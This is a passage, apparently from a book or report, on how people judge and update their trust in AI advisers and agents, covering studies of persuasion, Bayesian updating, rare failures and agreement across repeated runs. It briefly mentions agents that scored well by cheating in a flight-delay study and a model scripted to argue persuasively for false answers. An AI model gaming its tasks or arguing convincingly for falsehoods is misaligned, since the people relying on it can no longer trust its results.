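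People without feedback also noticed some errors. In the first conversation of Experiments 1 and 2, before the adviser had any record, it persuaded 84% of the people who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. In Experiment 2, people also said afterwards that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes, but they ended up following the never-right one just as often. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer on a question, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

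The hints, which stated an answer without an argument, persuaded far fewer people than conversations did. But with feedback, people learned to ignore the bad hints. They may have learned simply whether a source tends to be right, without needing rapport with it.

In the comparison with human advisers, participants ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of all conversations and with the person in 65%. A good record helped the AI much more than it helped the person. But the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and they had to defend an answer whether or not they believed it. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Bad explanations may have kept the human advisers from getting credit for being right, so the result doesn't show that people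 prefer AI to an expert.

Several features of the experiments limit how far the results generalize. The questions were short puzzles, and participants earned nothing for correct answers. Experiments 1 to 3 used students at one American university. Experiment 4 used adults recruited online but had no group without feedback. Everyone had five short conversations in one sitting, whereas real users may have hundreds over months. The errors were also scripted, with the model instructed to defend false answers as persuasively as it could. A system that errs by accident might show signs of error more or less often.

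The design also made the number of agreements useless for judging the adviser, though people could normally use it as a clue. Whatever the adviser's quality, it agreed with the participant in exactly two of the first four conversations, and the participant's own answers were right in exactly two.

### What people go by instead

When people can't tell whether an answer is right, they often judge it by how it looks. The University of Maryland account of the probing study lists cues such as a professional tone, fast replies and the presence of source citations. A citation is useful evidence if the user opens it and finds the claim there, but participants could be reassured without checking. Fluency is no guide when a system writes equally well for true and false claims. In the adviser experiments, the same model wrote both the true and the false arguments.

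Another cue is whether the system follows instructions. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) observed people with little experience of charts as they used ChatGPT to make them. Seven participants took its ability to follow their instructions as a sign that they could trust it. On a five-point scale, participants' confidence in the output averaged 3.73 and their intention to verify it averaged 2.93. The researchers judged 42 of the charts unusable or hard to use, and ChatGPT did not identify a problem in any of them. When one participant tried to reduce clutter by asking for two variables to be put on different axes, ChatGPT did so and the chart became unusable. An agent can likewise follow Maria's instructions exactly and still file a report that the auditors reject.

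Friendliness matters less than some headline figures suggest. In *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game in which they saw only the opening words of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. Adding greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" without changing how the AI expressed its confidence raised reliance by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance between people who saw the AI as more competent and those who saw it as less competent, but that is a correlation. Jones and colleagues found a larger association with flattery. The odds of winning participants over were about 2.5 times as high when the adviser's first message flattered them. Flattery was not assigned at random either, so it may not have been the cause.

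Agreement with one's own view is a better cue than any of these, if one's own view is good. Take questions with two options, and suppose that the user is right with probability $u$, the system with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement rate} = up + (1-u)(1-p)$$

If the user is right 90% of the time, a system with an 80% success rate will agree with them on 74% of questions and a system with a 60% rate on 58%, a difference the user can detect after enough questions. If the user is right only 55% of the time, as people in the adviser experiments were when they felt at least 90% confident, the figures fall to 53% and 51%. The user then learns almost nothing from agreement about which system is more reliable, and can't tell that this is so from how confident they feel.

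Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people use a model's agreement with their own judgments to decide how much to rely on it. Participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The first 20 cases were ones people tend to feel confident about, sometimes wrongly. Depending on the group, the model matched the usual human prediction on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Participants never learned which predictions were correct. On ten further cases, the level of earlier agreement significantly affected how much they relied on the model.

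In another experiment, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on 50% or 80% of them. Participants' reliance then depended mostly on that figure and no longer on agreement, even though the figure didn't show which answers were right.

A third experiment varied how sure people felt when they agreed and when they disagreed with the model. Confident disagreement lowered their reliance on the model if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt sure about, but had no effect if the agreements had come on cases they found uncertain.

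The danger is greatest when the model's errors aren't independent of the user's. A model that shares its user's biases can agree with the user every time and be wrong whenever the user is. If Maria has always assigned airport meals to the wrong budget, an agent that does the same will look correct to her. Lu and Yin warn that people may overtrust such a model and undertrust one that is right where they are wrong, even though the second model could help them most.

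### A procedure for choosing trials

Maria can avoid most of these problems with some preparation.

1. She draws the tasks from real work, for example by picking ten of last quarter's expense reports at random. He, Bharos and Gadiraju, in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, point out that performance on one set of data is an unreliable guide when later cases differ from it. If she is worried about handwritten receipts, she can add more of them, but she should count those results separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.

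2. She makes sure that she can check the answers. Old reports that an auditor has already corrected are ideal. To test the agent on budget forecasts, she can give it only the records up to an earlier year and compare its forecast with what the company went on to spend.

3. She writes down what counts as success before the first run: the total matches the receipts, every cost is in the right budget and nothing is missing. Otherwise she may excuse an error because the rest of the report looks good. The rule should also cover how the agent got its result, since an agent can score well by cheating, as some did in the flight-delay study.

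4. If there is no corrected version, she works out the answer herself before she reads the agent's. Trattner cites evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice when they have to make their own judgement first.

5. She fixes the number of runs in advance and records every result, including the ones she can't score. Suppose seven reports out of ten are right, one is wrong and two are impossible to check. The agent's success rate on those ten is then somewhere between 70% and 90%. Leaving out the two unchecked reports would give 88%, which is a fair estimate only if the agent does as well on reports she can't check as on those she can.

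## How people change their estimate after each success or failure

After Maria scores a run, she has to decide how much to change her estimate of the agent's reliability. Psychologists studied this kind of judgement for decades before AI agents existed, and two of their best-known findings seem to contradict each other. People draw strong conclusions from small samples, but they also change their minds too little when they see new evidence.

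### Too much from a small sample

In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked psychologists at professional meetings to imagine an experiment that had tested 20 people and found a statistically significant result, one that chance alone would seldom produce. The psychologists estimated the probability that a further 10 people, analysed separately, would also give a significant result. Their median answer was 85%. A reasonable answer is about 48%, partly because the new group is half the size. Only 9 of the 84 psychologists answered between 40% and 60%.

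According to the law of large numbers, very large samples closely resemble the population they come from. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people, including trained scientists, also believe in a "law of small numbers" and expect small samples to be just as representative. In their example, a psychologist offers infants two toys and finds that four of the first five prefer the same one. Many psychologists would already feel some confidence that the preference was real, but if infants chose at random, at least four of five would choose the same toy three times in eight. Similarly, an agent that gets each expense report right only half the time has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right.

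Someone who expects small samples to agree will look for a reason when they don't. Another question described a student who had found a striking effect in 40 animals and then a weaker one, in the same direction, in 20 more. The most popular advice, from 30 of 77 psychologists, was to look for an explanation of the difference, although chance could easily have produced it. An agent's results also vary by chance. If an agent always has a 60% chance of success, two batches of five runs will differ by at least two successes about a third of the time. A user who gets four successes on Monday and two on Tuesday may blame Tuesday's prompt or suspect that the provider has changed the model. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people who always find a cause rarely notice how much samples vary by chance, so they go on expecting small samples to agree.

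The gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance corrects itself, has the same cause. Suppose the average IQ in a city is 100, and the first of 50 randomly chosen children scores 150. The expected average for all 50 is then 101, but many people still say 100, as if the other children would make up for the first. Similarly, if an agent with an 80% success rate fails the first two of ten runs, Maria should expect 6.4 successes in total, not eight.

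### Too little from each observation

In a classic type of experiment from the 1960s, a bag holds either 70% red chips and 30% blue ones or the reverse, with equal probability. The experimenter draws chips at random, and the participant estimates the probability that the bag is mostly red. By Bayes' rule, each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. After eight red chips and four blue, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

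People in such experiments changed their estimates in the right direction but by too little, which is called conservatism. Edwards, in *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013), a chapter first published in 1968, estimated that people need two to five observations to change their estimate as much as one observation should. At that rate, someone who saw the twelve chips would give an estimate between 66% and 84%.

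*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments in which the shortfall stayed the same regardless of how much data people saw or what they had believed beforehand. The shortfall was smaller when each observation carried less information. People also learned more when they were paid for good estimates.

Some conservatism is reasonable caution. A participant who suspects that the draws aren't random should change their estimate less than the formula requires, and so should a user who can't properly check an agent's work.

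But caution can't explain why the psychologists who answered the questionnaire found more certainty in the data than the data contained. Tversky and Kahneman noted this conflict with Edwards in a footnote.

### How good the record looks and how long it is

In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed an explanation that allows for both errors. According to Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1992), people attend to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and give too little attention to its weight, meaning how much of it there is or how credible it is. A reader of a recommendation letter, for example, notices how warm it is and thinks too little about whether the writer is a good judge. If so, people will be overconfident when the evidence is extreme but scanty, and underconfident when it is moderate but plentiful. Griffin and Tversky found this pattern in a game of chance,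 where strength was the proportion of one outcome and weight was the sample size. They also found it when people answered general knowledge questions and predicted behaviour.

For an agent, strength is the observed success rate and weight is the number of runs. In the earlier choice between a 90% agent and a 70% one, five successes in five runs left Maria 78% confident that she had the better one. If she instead sees 43 successes in 50 runs, she should be 96% confident. If she judges by the success rate alone, she will find the shorter, perfect record more convincing, though the longer one is much better evidence that she has the 90% agent.

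This accounts for both of the older findings. The psychologists were overconfident because they had an impressive result from only 20 people. The participants with the bag were underconfident because the mixture of colours they saw was only moderately lopsided, even though it came from twelve chips. The explanation fits less well with Phillips and Edwards' finding that conservatism stayed constant as the number of chips grew. If people neglect the amount of evidence, they should fall further behind Bayes' rule as they see more chips. People may find it harder to ignore the number of chips when they revise an estimate after each one than when they judge a whole sample at once.

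*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) finds in experiments that people tend to change their estimate too much when a single observation should move it from 50% to less than about 64%. When the observation should move it further, they tend to change it too little. On the paper's fitted curve, an observation that should take people to 55% takes them to about 56%, and one that should take them to 90% takes them only to about 83%. People who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning made larger errors of both kinds.

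If the same holds for agents, people will treat successes and failures differently. Suppose a user thinks an agent is equally likely to have a 90% or a 70% success rate. One success should raise the chance that it is the better agent only from 50% to 56%, because both kinds usually succeed, while one failure should lower it to 25%. The curve gives 58% after the success and 28% after the failure, so this user would overreact to the success and underreact to the failure, though both errors are small for a single run.

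The participants could also buy observations, and they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. They especially undervalued sets of several strong observations. A user with the same habit would test an agent on another easy report, which nearly any agent can produce, when several difficult ones would be more informative.

### Half the Bayesian rate

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how people change their estimates of an AI system's reliability. They had 240 adults in the United States complete three tasks, ten trials each, in random order. They scripted the AI's answers to be right in 30% of trials for checking grammar, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. In each trial, people chose whether to use the AI's answer or give their own. They then saw the correct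 answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

To know how far somebody should move, the researchers needed the weight of that person's prior. They got it by asking beforehand what the person would believe after one correct answer, and after one wrong one. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, and says that a correct answer would raise this to 73% and a wrong one would lower it to 63%. The updating rule for success probabilities then gives a prior worth nine imagined trials, because

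$$\frac{9 \times 0.70 + 1}{10} = 0.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{9 \times 0.70}{10} = 0.63$$

After trial number $t$, the change that Bayes' rule requires is

$$\Delta = \frac{f - m}{S + t}$$

where $f$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $m$ is the Bayesian estimate before the trial and $S$ is the weight of the prior. If the AI's first answer is wrong, the change is (0 − 0.70)/(9 + 1), or minus 7 percentage points. Biswas and colleagues found that people moved about half as far as this rule requires. At that rate, this person would drop by only 3.5 points, to 66.5%. The table continues the example through a grammar task in which the AI gets three answers out of ten right.

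| Outcomes so far | Bayes' rule | Half the Bayesian change at each step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| One wrong | 63% | 66.5% |
| Two wrong | 57% | 64% |
| Two wrong, one right | 61% | 65% |
| Seven wrong, three right | 49% | 59% |

After ten trials, the slow learner's estimate is still 29 percentage points above the AI's real success rate of 30%, but the estimate from Bayes' rule is also 19 points too high. Most of the error in this example comes from an optimistic prior and a short record, so telling people to react more strongly to each outcome would fix only part of it.

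The figure of one half changed little under different ways of handling doubtful answers. Many people gave impossible replies to the hypothetical questions, such as saying that a wrong answer would make them trust the AI more. With strict rules for excluding these replies, people changed their estimates at 0.52 times the Bayesian rate. With looser rules or substitute values for the weight of the prior, the figure was between 0.47 and 0.49.

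All these versions rely on the hypothetical questions or on substitute values. Someone who says one error would lower their estimate of the AI by seven points, and then lowers it by three, may be learning slowly. They may also have exaggerated how strongly they would react, in which case three points could be closer to the right response for them.

People also started from very different estimates. For each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation, starting estimates were about 8 percentage points higher. People who knew more about AI were also slightly more optimistic.

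Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher also tended to start the next task 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues call this carry-over irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since all three tasks appeared to use the same AI, and a system's record on one task can be some evidence of how it will do on another.

It is less clear whether people carried over what they had learned from one task to the next, because someone who is optimistic about AI in general will give high estimates in every task even if they learn nothing. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points per 10, which was indistinguishable from zero. However, with only two changes of task per person, this comparison tends to underestimate carry-over.

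The random order of the tasks provides better evidence of carry-over. In a model that left out people's own estimates, each extra 10 points of real accuracy in the previous task raised the next starting estimate by about 0.9 points. People who had just seen the 90% task therefore started about 5 points higher than people who had just seen the 30% task. Some of the carry-over was probably real, though small.

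### Most answers did not change at all

An average rate of one half could mean that everyone moves half as far as they should, or that half of them move the full distance and the rest don't move. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026), by the same researchers, reanalyses the data to separate these possibilities. After 67.3% of the trials, people gave exactly the same estimate as before. Across all the trials that could be analysed, they moved at 0.494 times the Bayesian rate, but when they changed their estimate, they moved at 0.949 times the Bayesian rate.

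Because the reanalysis measures the size of updates only among answers that changed, those answers could match Bayes' rule closely even if people's private opinions don't. Suppose Bayes' rule calls for a rise of 10 points, everyone's private opinion rises by 5, and everyone rounds their answer to the nearest ten. If the private opinions are spread evenly, half of the people will cross a rounding boundary and raise their answer by 10 points, while the other half won't change theirs. The answers that changed would then match Bayes' rule exactly, even though everyone had learned at half the proper rate.

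We can't tell from the data how often estimates stayed the same because of this kind of rounding. Some people may have been bored, or may have thought a change of two points was too small to report. Others may not have learned from the outcomes.

People who never changed their estimate over all 30 trials had no better reason to keep it than anyone else did. On average, the AI's results differed from their estimates as much as from other people's. Their estimates were off by about 30 points at both the start and the end of a task, while everyone else started with about the same error and reduced it to 21 points.

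Whether people changed an answer depended mainly on how surprising the outcome was. A failure was more likely to change the estimate of someone who expected success than of someone who expected failure. People changed 36% to 37% of answers after each of the first three trials, and 29% to 33% after later ones. Bayes' rule also requires smaller changes as evidence accumulates, so this decline isn't clear evidence of a bias toward making up one's mind early.

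This distinction matters for correcting a user's trust, because more results will help a user who adjusts their estimate too little after each one. If the user doesn't change their estimate at all after most results, showing them ten more may do little, and a running total might work better. The reanalysis suggests such totals but did not test them.

### The same record from an AI, a person or dice

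People also react differently to the same results depending on what they think produced them. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people the same 24 sequences, each with eight successes and failures. They told one group that the sequences came from an AI system predicting share prices, another that they came from a human forecaster, and a third that they came from dice, where a roll counted as a success if it beat a fixed but unknown number. After each sequence, participants said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success.

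To measure how people reacted to past success, the researchers paired each mostly successful sequence with one in which every success became a failure and every failure a success. The score was the share of times people counted on success after the mostly successful sequences minus the share after the mostly unsuccessful ones. A score of 1 would mean that people always bet on the majority outcome, and a score of 0 would mean that they ignored it. A second measure compared sequences with their reversals, which had the same number of successes but placed them early instead of late. On this measure, a negative score means that people expected a run of recent successes to end.

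| Supposed source | Reaction to more successes | Reaction to later successes |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecaster | 0.608 | about 0 |
| AI system | 0.560 | about 0 |
| Dice | 0.296 | −0.136 |

People clearly reacted more to an AI's record than to that of the dice, but the results conflict on whether they reacted less to the AI's record than to the human's. A comparison of one score per person found no significant difference, while a model of all 19,440 individual decisions found one. That model allows some people to be more optimistic than others, but assumes that everyone in a group reacts equally strongly to past success. If people differ in this too, the model's result will look more certain than it is. The comparison by person is safer to rely on, so the study gives only weak evidence that people treat AI and human records differently.

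The two analyses also disagree about reversals. In the simple comparison, only the dice group expected recent successes to give way to failures. In the larger model, the group judging the AI also expected this slightly, though much less than the dice group did.

The dice group made two mistakes. They expected a reversal, which is the gambler's fallacy, because the order of the rolls carries no information. They also reacted far too little to the number of successes. If all six possible thresholds were equally likely, six successes in eight rolls would give the next roll about a 70% chance of success, and two in eight would give it about 30%. The correct bet was therefore always on the outcome that had come up more often. People seem to have thought that they could learn nothing from a random process's record, although the rolls could reveal its success rate. A user who hears that an AI system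 picks its words at random could make the same mistake about its record.

Herold and colleagues didn't ask how strongly people should react to the forecasters. That's hard to determine because short-term share prices are difficult to predict and a good run may be luck. Their yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how far anyone's estimate moved, because someone who goes from 49% to 51% may change their answer, while someone who goes from 55% to 95% won't.

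### After a visible mistake

Conservatism suggests that people will lower their estimate of an agent's reliability too little after it makes errors, but research on algorithm aversion suggests they will lower it too much. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for a tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than the human alternative. Biswas and colleagues describe the drop in trust after a few visible errors as larger than Bayes' rule would justify.

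A large drop isn't always an overreaction, because a prior with little weight should change a lot after one failure. If a new user expects 95% success with a prior worth only two imagined trials, one failure should lower their estimate to 63%. People who assume that software nearly always works but have never tested an agent may be in this position, and if so they are right to lower their estimate sharply. The mistake Dietvorst and colleagues identified is then choosing a human who does worse.

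Later researchers found exceptions. Herold and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, who found that people can prefer algorithmic advice, especially if they see the algorithm as competent or the task as objective. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even if only slightly.

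Participants in the experiment by Herold and colleagues showed little aversion to AI. At the end, they chose whether their last sequence would come from an AI system or a person. About four in five of the dice group, who had seen neither, chose the AI. Among those who had been betting on an AI's predictions, 65% chose AI again after hearing that their bets had gone well, and 47% after hearing that they had gone badly. People who had been betting on human forecasters also stayed with them less often after bad feedback, and the difference between the groups was not significant. But the feedback was about how well the participants had bet, so the experiment doesn't show how they would react to an AI's own mistake.

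In the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, which compares successes and failures more directly, people were slightly less likely to change their estimate after a success than after an equally surprising failure. This is consistent with people being slightly more sensitive to errors, but it could also happen because people with high estimates have little room to raise them.

Someone can also be both conservative and averse to algorithms, because even a small drop in their estimate can make them prefer to do the work themselves. For example, a person who believes they would get 78% of the reports right might lower their estimate for the agent from 80% to 75% after an error. That is a smaller change than the error warrants, but it is enough for them to stop using the agent.

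### First impressions and recent results

If an agent stays the same and its runs are independent, the order of its successes and failures shouldn't affect the final estimate, but human judgement often depends on order. In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn described how people may give too much weight to early evidence (a primacy effect) or to late evidence (a recency effect). Biswas and colleagues cite studies that found each effect, including research in which first impressions of an AI system shaped how much people later relied on it.

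A simple learning rule shows how large a recency effect can be. Suppose a user starts at 50% and after each run moves a fifth of the way from their current estimate towards the outcome, which counts as 100% for a success and 0% for a failure. The user ends at 46% after seven successes followed by three failures, but at 84% if the three failures come first. Bayes' rule would give the same estimate for both orders if the agent's success rate were fixed. The learning rule makes sense only if the agent may have changed between runs, for example because the provider replaced the model, since the latest runs are then better evidence about the current system.

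First impressions can last even if people weigh all their evidence correctly, because those impressions affect how much more evidence people collect. If 100 people try an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, and everyone whose first run fails gives up, about 20 people will leave with a low opinion and never see the successes that would have raised it. The other 80 will go on to see some failures, which can bring their estimates down towards the truth. When people are free to stop using an agent, underestimates of its reliability therefore tend to last longer than overestimates.

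### Failures too rare to have been seen

Overtrust lasts longest for failures that people haven't seen yet. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to learn them by sampling its outcomes. The people who learned from experience chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. Hertwig and colleagues suggested that this happened because people took small samples, in which a rare outcome may not appear, and gave too much weight to the most recent outcomes.

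Small samples would be enough to cause this even in people with perfect memories. Suppose 100 people each give ten runs to an agent that succeeds 98% of the time, and take the success rate they see at face value:

| Failures in ten runs | People, on average | Success rate they see | Error against the real 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 100% | 2 points too high |
| One | 17 | 90% | 8 points too low |
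| Two or more | 2 | 80% or less | At least 18 points too low |

(The numbers of people add up to 101 because of rounding.) The observed rate averaged over everyone is exactly right, but nobody's estimate is. Four in five people overtrust the agent a little, and the rest undertrust it by much more. If asked, most would say that the agent never fails, and a few would say that it fails quite often.

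A two-point error matters when it makes an agent that sometimes fails look like one that never does. Suppose Maria's office saves €15 of work on each report it doesn't check and spends €1,000 correcting each wrong one. At a 2% failure rate, failures cost an average of €20 per report, so the office loses money by not checking. But after ten reports without a failure, it will seem to have saved €150.

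By Bayes' rule, someone who began with no idea how good the agent was should estimate its success rate at 92% after ten successes and no failures, not 100%. A conservative learner would estimate lower. But a person can give a cautious number when asked and still behave as if failure were impossible, because they haven't seen the agent fail and so don't think of it.

Doing more runs helps only slowly. Maria would need 35 runs for an even chance of seeing at least one failure from this agent, and 149 for a 95% chance. Pooling results is quicker. If ten colleagues each do ten runs on randomly drawn reports and record every result, including successes, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will see a failure.

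## Running the same prompt again: what agreement and disagreement show

Running the same prompt again can reveal an error even when the user can't check the answer. Suppose Maria gives the expense agent a colleague's receipts from Prague twice, starting afresh each time, and it totals them at €1,240 in one run and €1,310 in the other. The receipts have only one correct total, so she knows without opening a receipt that at least one run is wrong. She can't tell which, and both may be wrong.

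Repeated runs set an upper limit on how often the agent was right. If six of ten runs give €1,240 and the other four give something else, at most six are correct.

Comparing repeated answers works only when one answer rules out another. Two good summaries of the same trip can differ in every sentence. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of ChatGPT's answers to 20 questions and sorted the differences into five kinds, ranging from a different main answer to a paraphrase, which was the most common.

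### When two answers agree

Agreement is harder to interpret. Let $p$ be the chance that a run gives the right answer, and $c$ the chance that two wrong runs give the same wrong answer. Two runs agree either because both are right, with probability $p^2$, or because both make the same mistake, with probability $(1-p)^2c$. So

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{two runs agree}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2c}$$

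For a system that is right 60% of the time, the value of a matching second answer depends heavily on $c$:

| How often two wrong runs match | Chance that the answer is right after two runs agree |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96% |
| 75% | 75% |
| Always | 69% |

A total in euros can be wrong in many ways, so two matching totals are better evidence than two matching answers to a yes-or-no question.

Agreement between runs is evidence of correctness only to the extent that errors vary from run to run. The table assumes a 60% chance of a right answer on every question. If the system instead always gets the same 60 of 100 questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 40, two runs always agree, and the chance that an answer is right stays at 60% however often the user reruns the prompt.

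### A puzzle that most runs got wrong

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) gave GPT-4 a puzzle about three unrelated people and asked which of them has an elder brother. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The answer is Clarissa, because Keira's brother must be younger than she is and Olive's elder sibling is a sister.

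The paper prints ten of GPT-4's answers. Eight begin by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Two of the eight go on to say that Clarissa has an elder brother, but even if we count those for her, she gets only four votes out of ten.

When a model usually gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote over more runs is less likely to be right. Suppose the right answer is Clarissa, and the model names Clarissa in 20% of runs and Keira in the rest. A single run is right 20% of the time, the majority of three runs 10% of the time, and the majority of five 6%. Three runs will all name Keira 51% of the time and all name Clarissa less than 1% of the time, so a user who trusts any answer that comes up three times in a row would nearly always trust the wrong one.

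Reading the answers works better than counting them. Five of the eight answers that begin with Keira also include the claim that her brother must be younger than her, which contradicts their first sentence. Someone who noticed this could solve the puzzle from the original wording without a vote.

### How well agreement predicts accuracy in recent models

Models newer than GPT-4 also repeat their mistakes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each person ran each of their questions 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

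Greater agreement went with greater accuracy in every comparison, but the correlation was only between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. In 77% of cases on the science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeated its answers less often and was about as accurate. With a prompt to reason step by step, 28% of GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers were wrong.

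Ding also asked three Claude models 48 of the science questions, ten times each. The error rate among high-agreement answers was 43% for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. These figures are rough, and a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would cause correct high-agreement answers to be counted as errors. Stronger models get more of these questions right, so the error rates don't apply to them.

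A second company's model is not a fully independent check. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet were both wrong on 14 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. By chance, they would have matched only 38% of the time.

Many current models reason at length before they answer, but the GPT-4.1 models don't. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by testing two open Qwen3 models that can answer with or without it. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model, the match rate rose from 30% to 49% on a set of mathematics problems and from 61% to 74% on GPQA Diamond.

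Although a reasoning model's mistakes are more likely to recur when the same prompt is run again, it makes fewer of them. With reasoning, the average share of problems that models got right in fewer than half of their runs fell from 37% to 14%.

Agreement still helped sort right answers from wrong ones. With reasoning on, a randomly chosen right answer had higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the problems. This is compatible with Ding's less favorable result, because a score can rank answers well even when many of the top-ranked answers are wrong. If a model fails half of the questions and often gives the same wrong answer, its high-agreement answers will include many mistakes.

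Althoubi also describes a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues that shows where this kind of sorting fails. They drew 15 answers to each question and used disagreement among the answers to detect errors. On the same measure, where guessing scores 50%, the method scored 88% for errors that varied between samples. It scored only 46% for errors that the model repeated in all 15, because those errors look exactly like the system's most dependable answers.

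### How people read several answers

Swoopes and colleagues included the puzzle in a study of whether seeing many answers changes people's trust. They recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all graduate students. Each person got one of four questions: the puzzle, who invented the lightbulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and why, or how a senior engineer should keep a healthy work-life balance. After answering it themselves, they saw three displays of GPT-4's answers: a single answer, ten answers, and another ten with similar passages highlighted in colour. Half saw the single answer first, and half saw it last. After each display, everyone rated their workload, their trust in the system and how human it seemed.

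The type of display had no significant effect on any of these ratings. Responses in the interviews were more varied. On the puzzle, one participant took the conflicting answers as a sign that the system had "no idea what it's talking about". A participant with the lightbulb question thought the differing answers showed how much the system knew. Another, who had asked for advice, said having more options raised their trust because they could always find something they approved of. On the Jupiter question, where the main answer stayed the same, one person said they wouldn't even check Google.

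With only 19 people, the study can rule out a large shift in trust that affects nearly everyone in the same direction, but not a moderate one. If a second display typically moved people's ratings by half a standard deviation, a simple comparison of two displays would detect the shift only about half the time.

The average could also hide real effects. Ten consistent answers about Jupiter should raise trust and ten conflicting answers to the puzzle should lower it, so the average change could be near zero even if the display worked well. About five people saw each question, which is far too few to test this. The interviews show that some people take varied answers as a sign of knowledge, but not how many do. Even a reaction that none of the 19 participants had could occur in up to about 15% of similar people.

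Later work sometimes overstates these findings. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites Swoopes and colleagues as showing that single answers encourage undue trust, but the trust ratings in the Swoopes study showed no such effect.

In a larger experiment, Lee and colleagues asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant and then answered three questions about the content. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable, which is sensible because it had been wrong at least once.

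The paper also reports that conflict improved comprehension, but the evidence is weaker. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, and the benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many passages were correct. The benefit was clear with two passages but absent with three. The comprehension score also included giving the true answer, so someone who read only the passage about Germany and remembered it perfectly lost a point.

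The clearest result is that disagreement among the passages made people somewhat less likely to follow the AI but didn't help them tell a correct majority from a wrong one. When all the passages agreed, or there was only one, 54 of the 57 people who had first given a different answer switched to the AI's. When one of three passages disagreed with the other two, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer. They switched at almost the same rate whether the majority was right (27 of 38) or wrong (11 of 16).

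Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a system is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. They base this on a single question about Nobel laureates, which is limited evidence for the recommendation.

People also notice when an answer contradicts itself. In August 2025, Chen, Kim and colleagues showed 604 people a fictitious AI system's answers to eight factual questions with two options each (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, 2026). Half of the answers contradicted themselves. For example, one said that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the area bans diving. Participants chose the system's option 85% of the time when its answer was consistent and 62% of the time when it wasn't.

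Before the task, most participants watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with the system overall. But among those who watched the machine video, which explained how the models generate text, contradictions cut agreement from 87% to 57%, a larger drop than in the other groups.

In this experiment, contradictions were equally common in right and wrong answers, so they couldn't help people identify the wrong ones. The experiment builds on an earlier study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. In both studies, the inconsistency was within a single response, so a reader could spot it without running the prompt again. To notice a conflict between runs, a reader has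 to see more than one.

### Displays that mark what recurs

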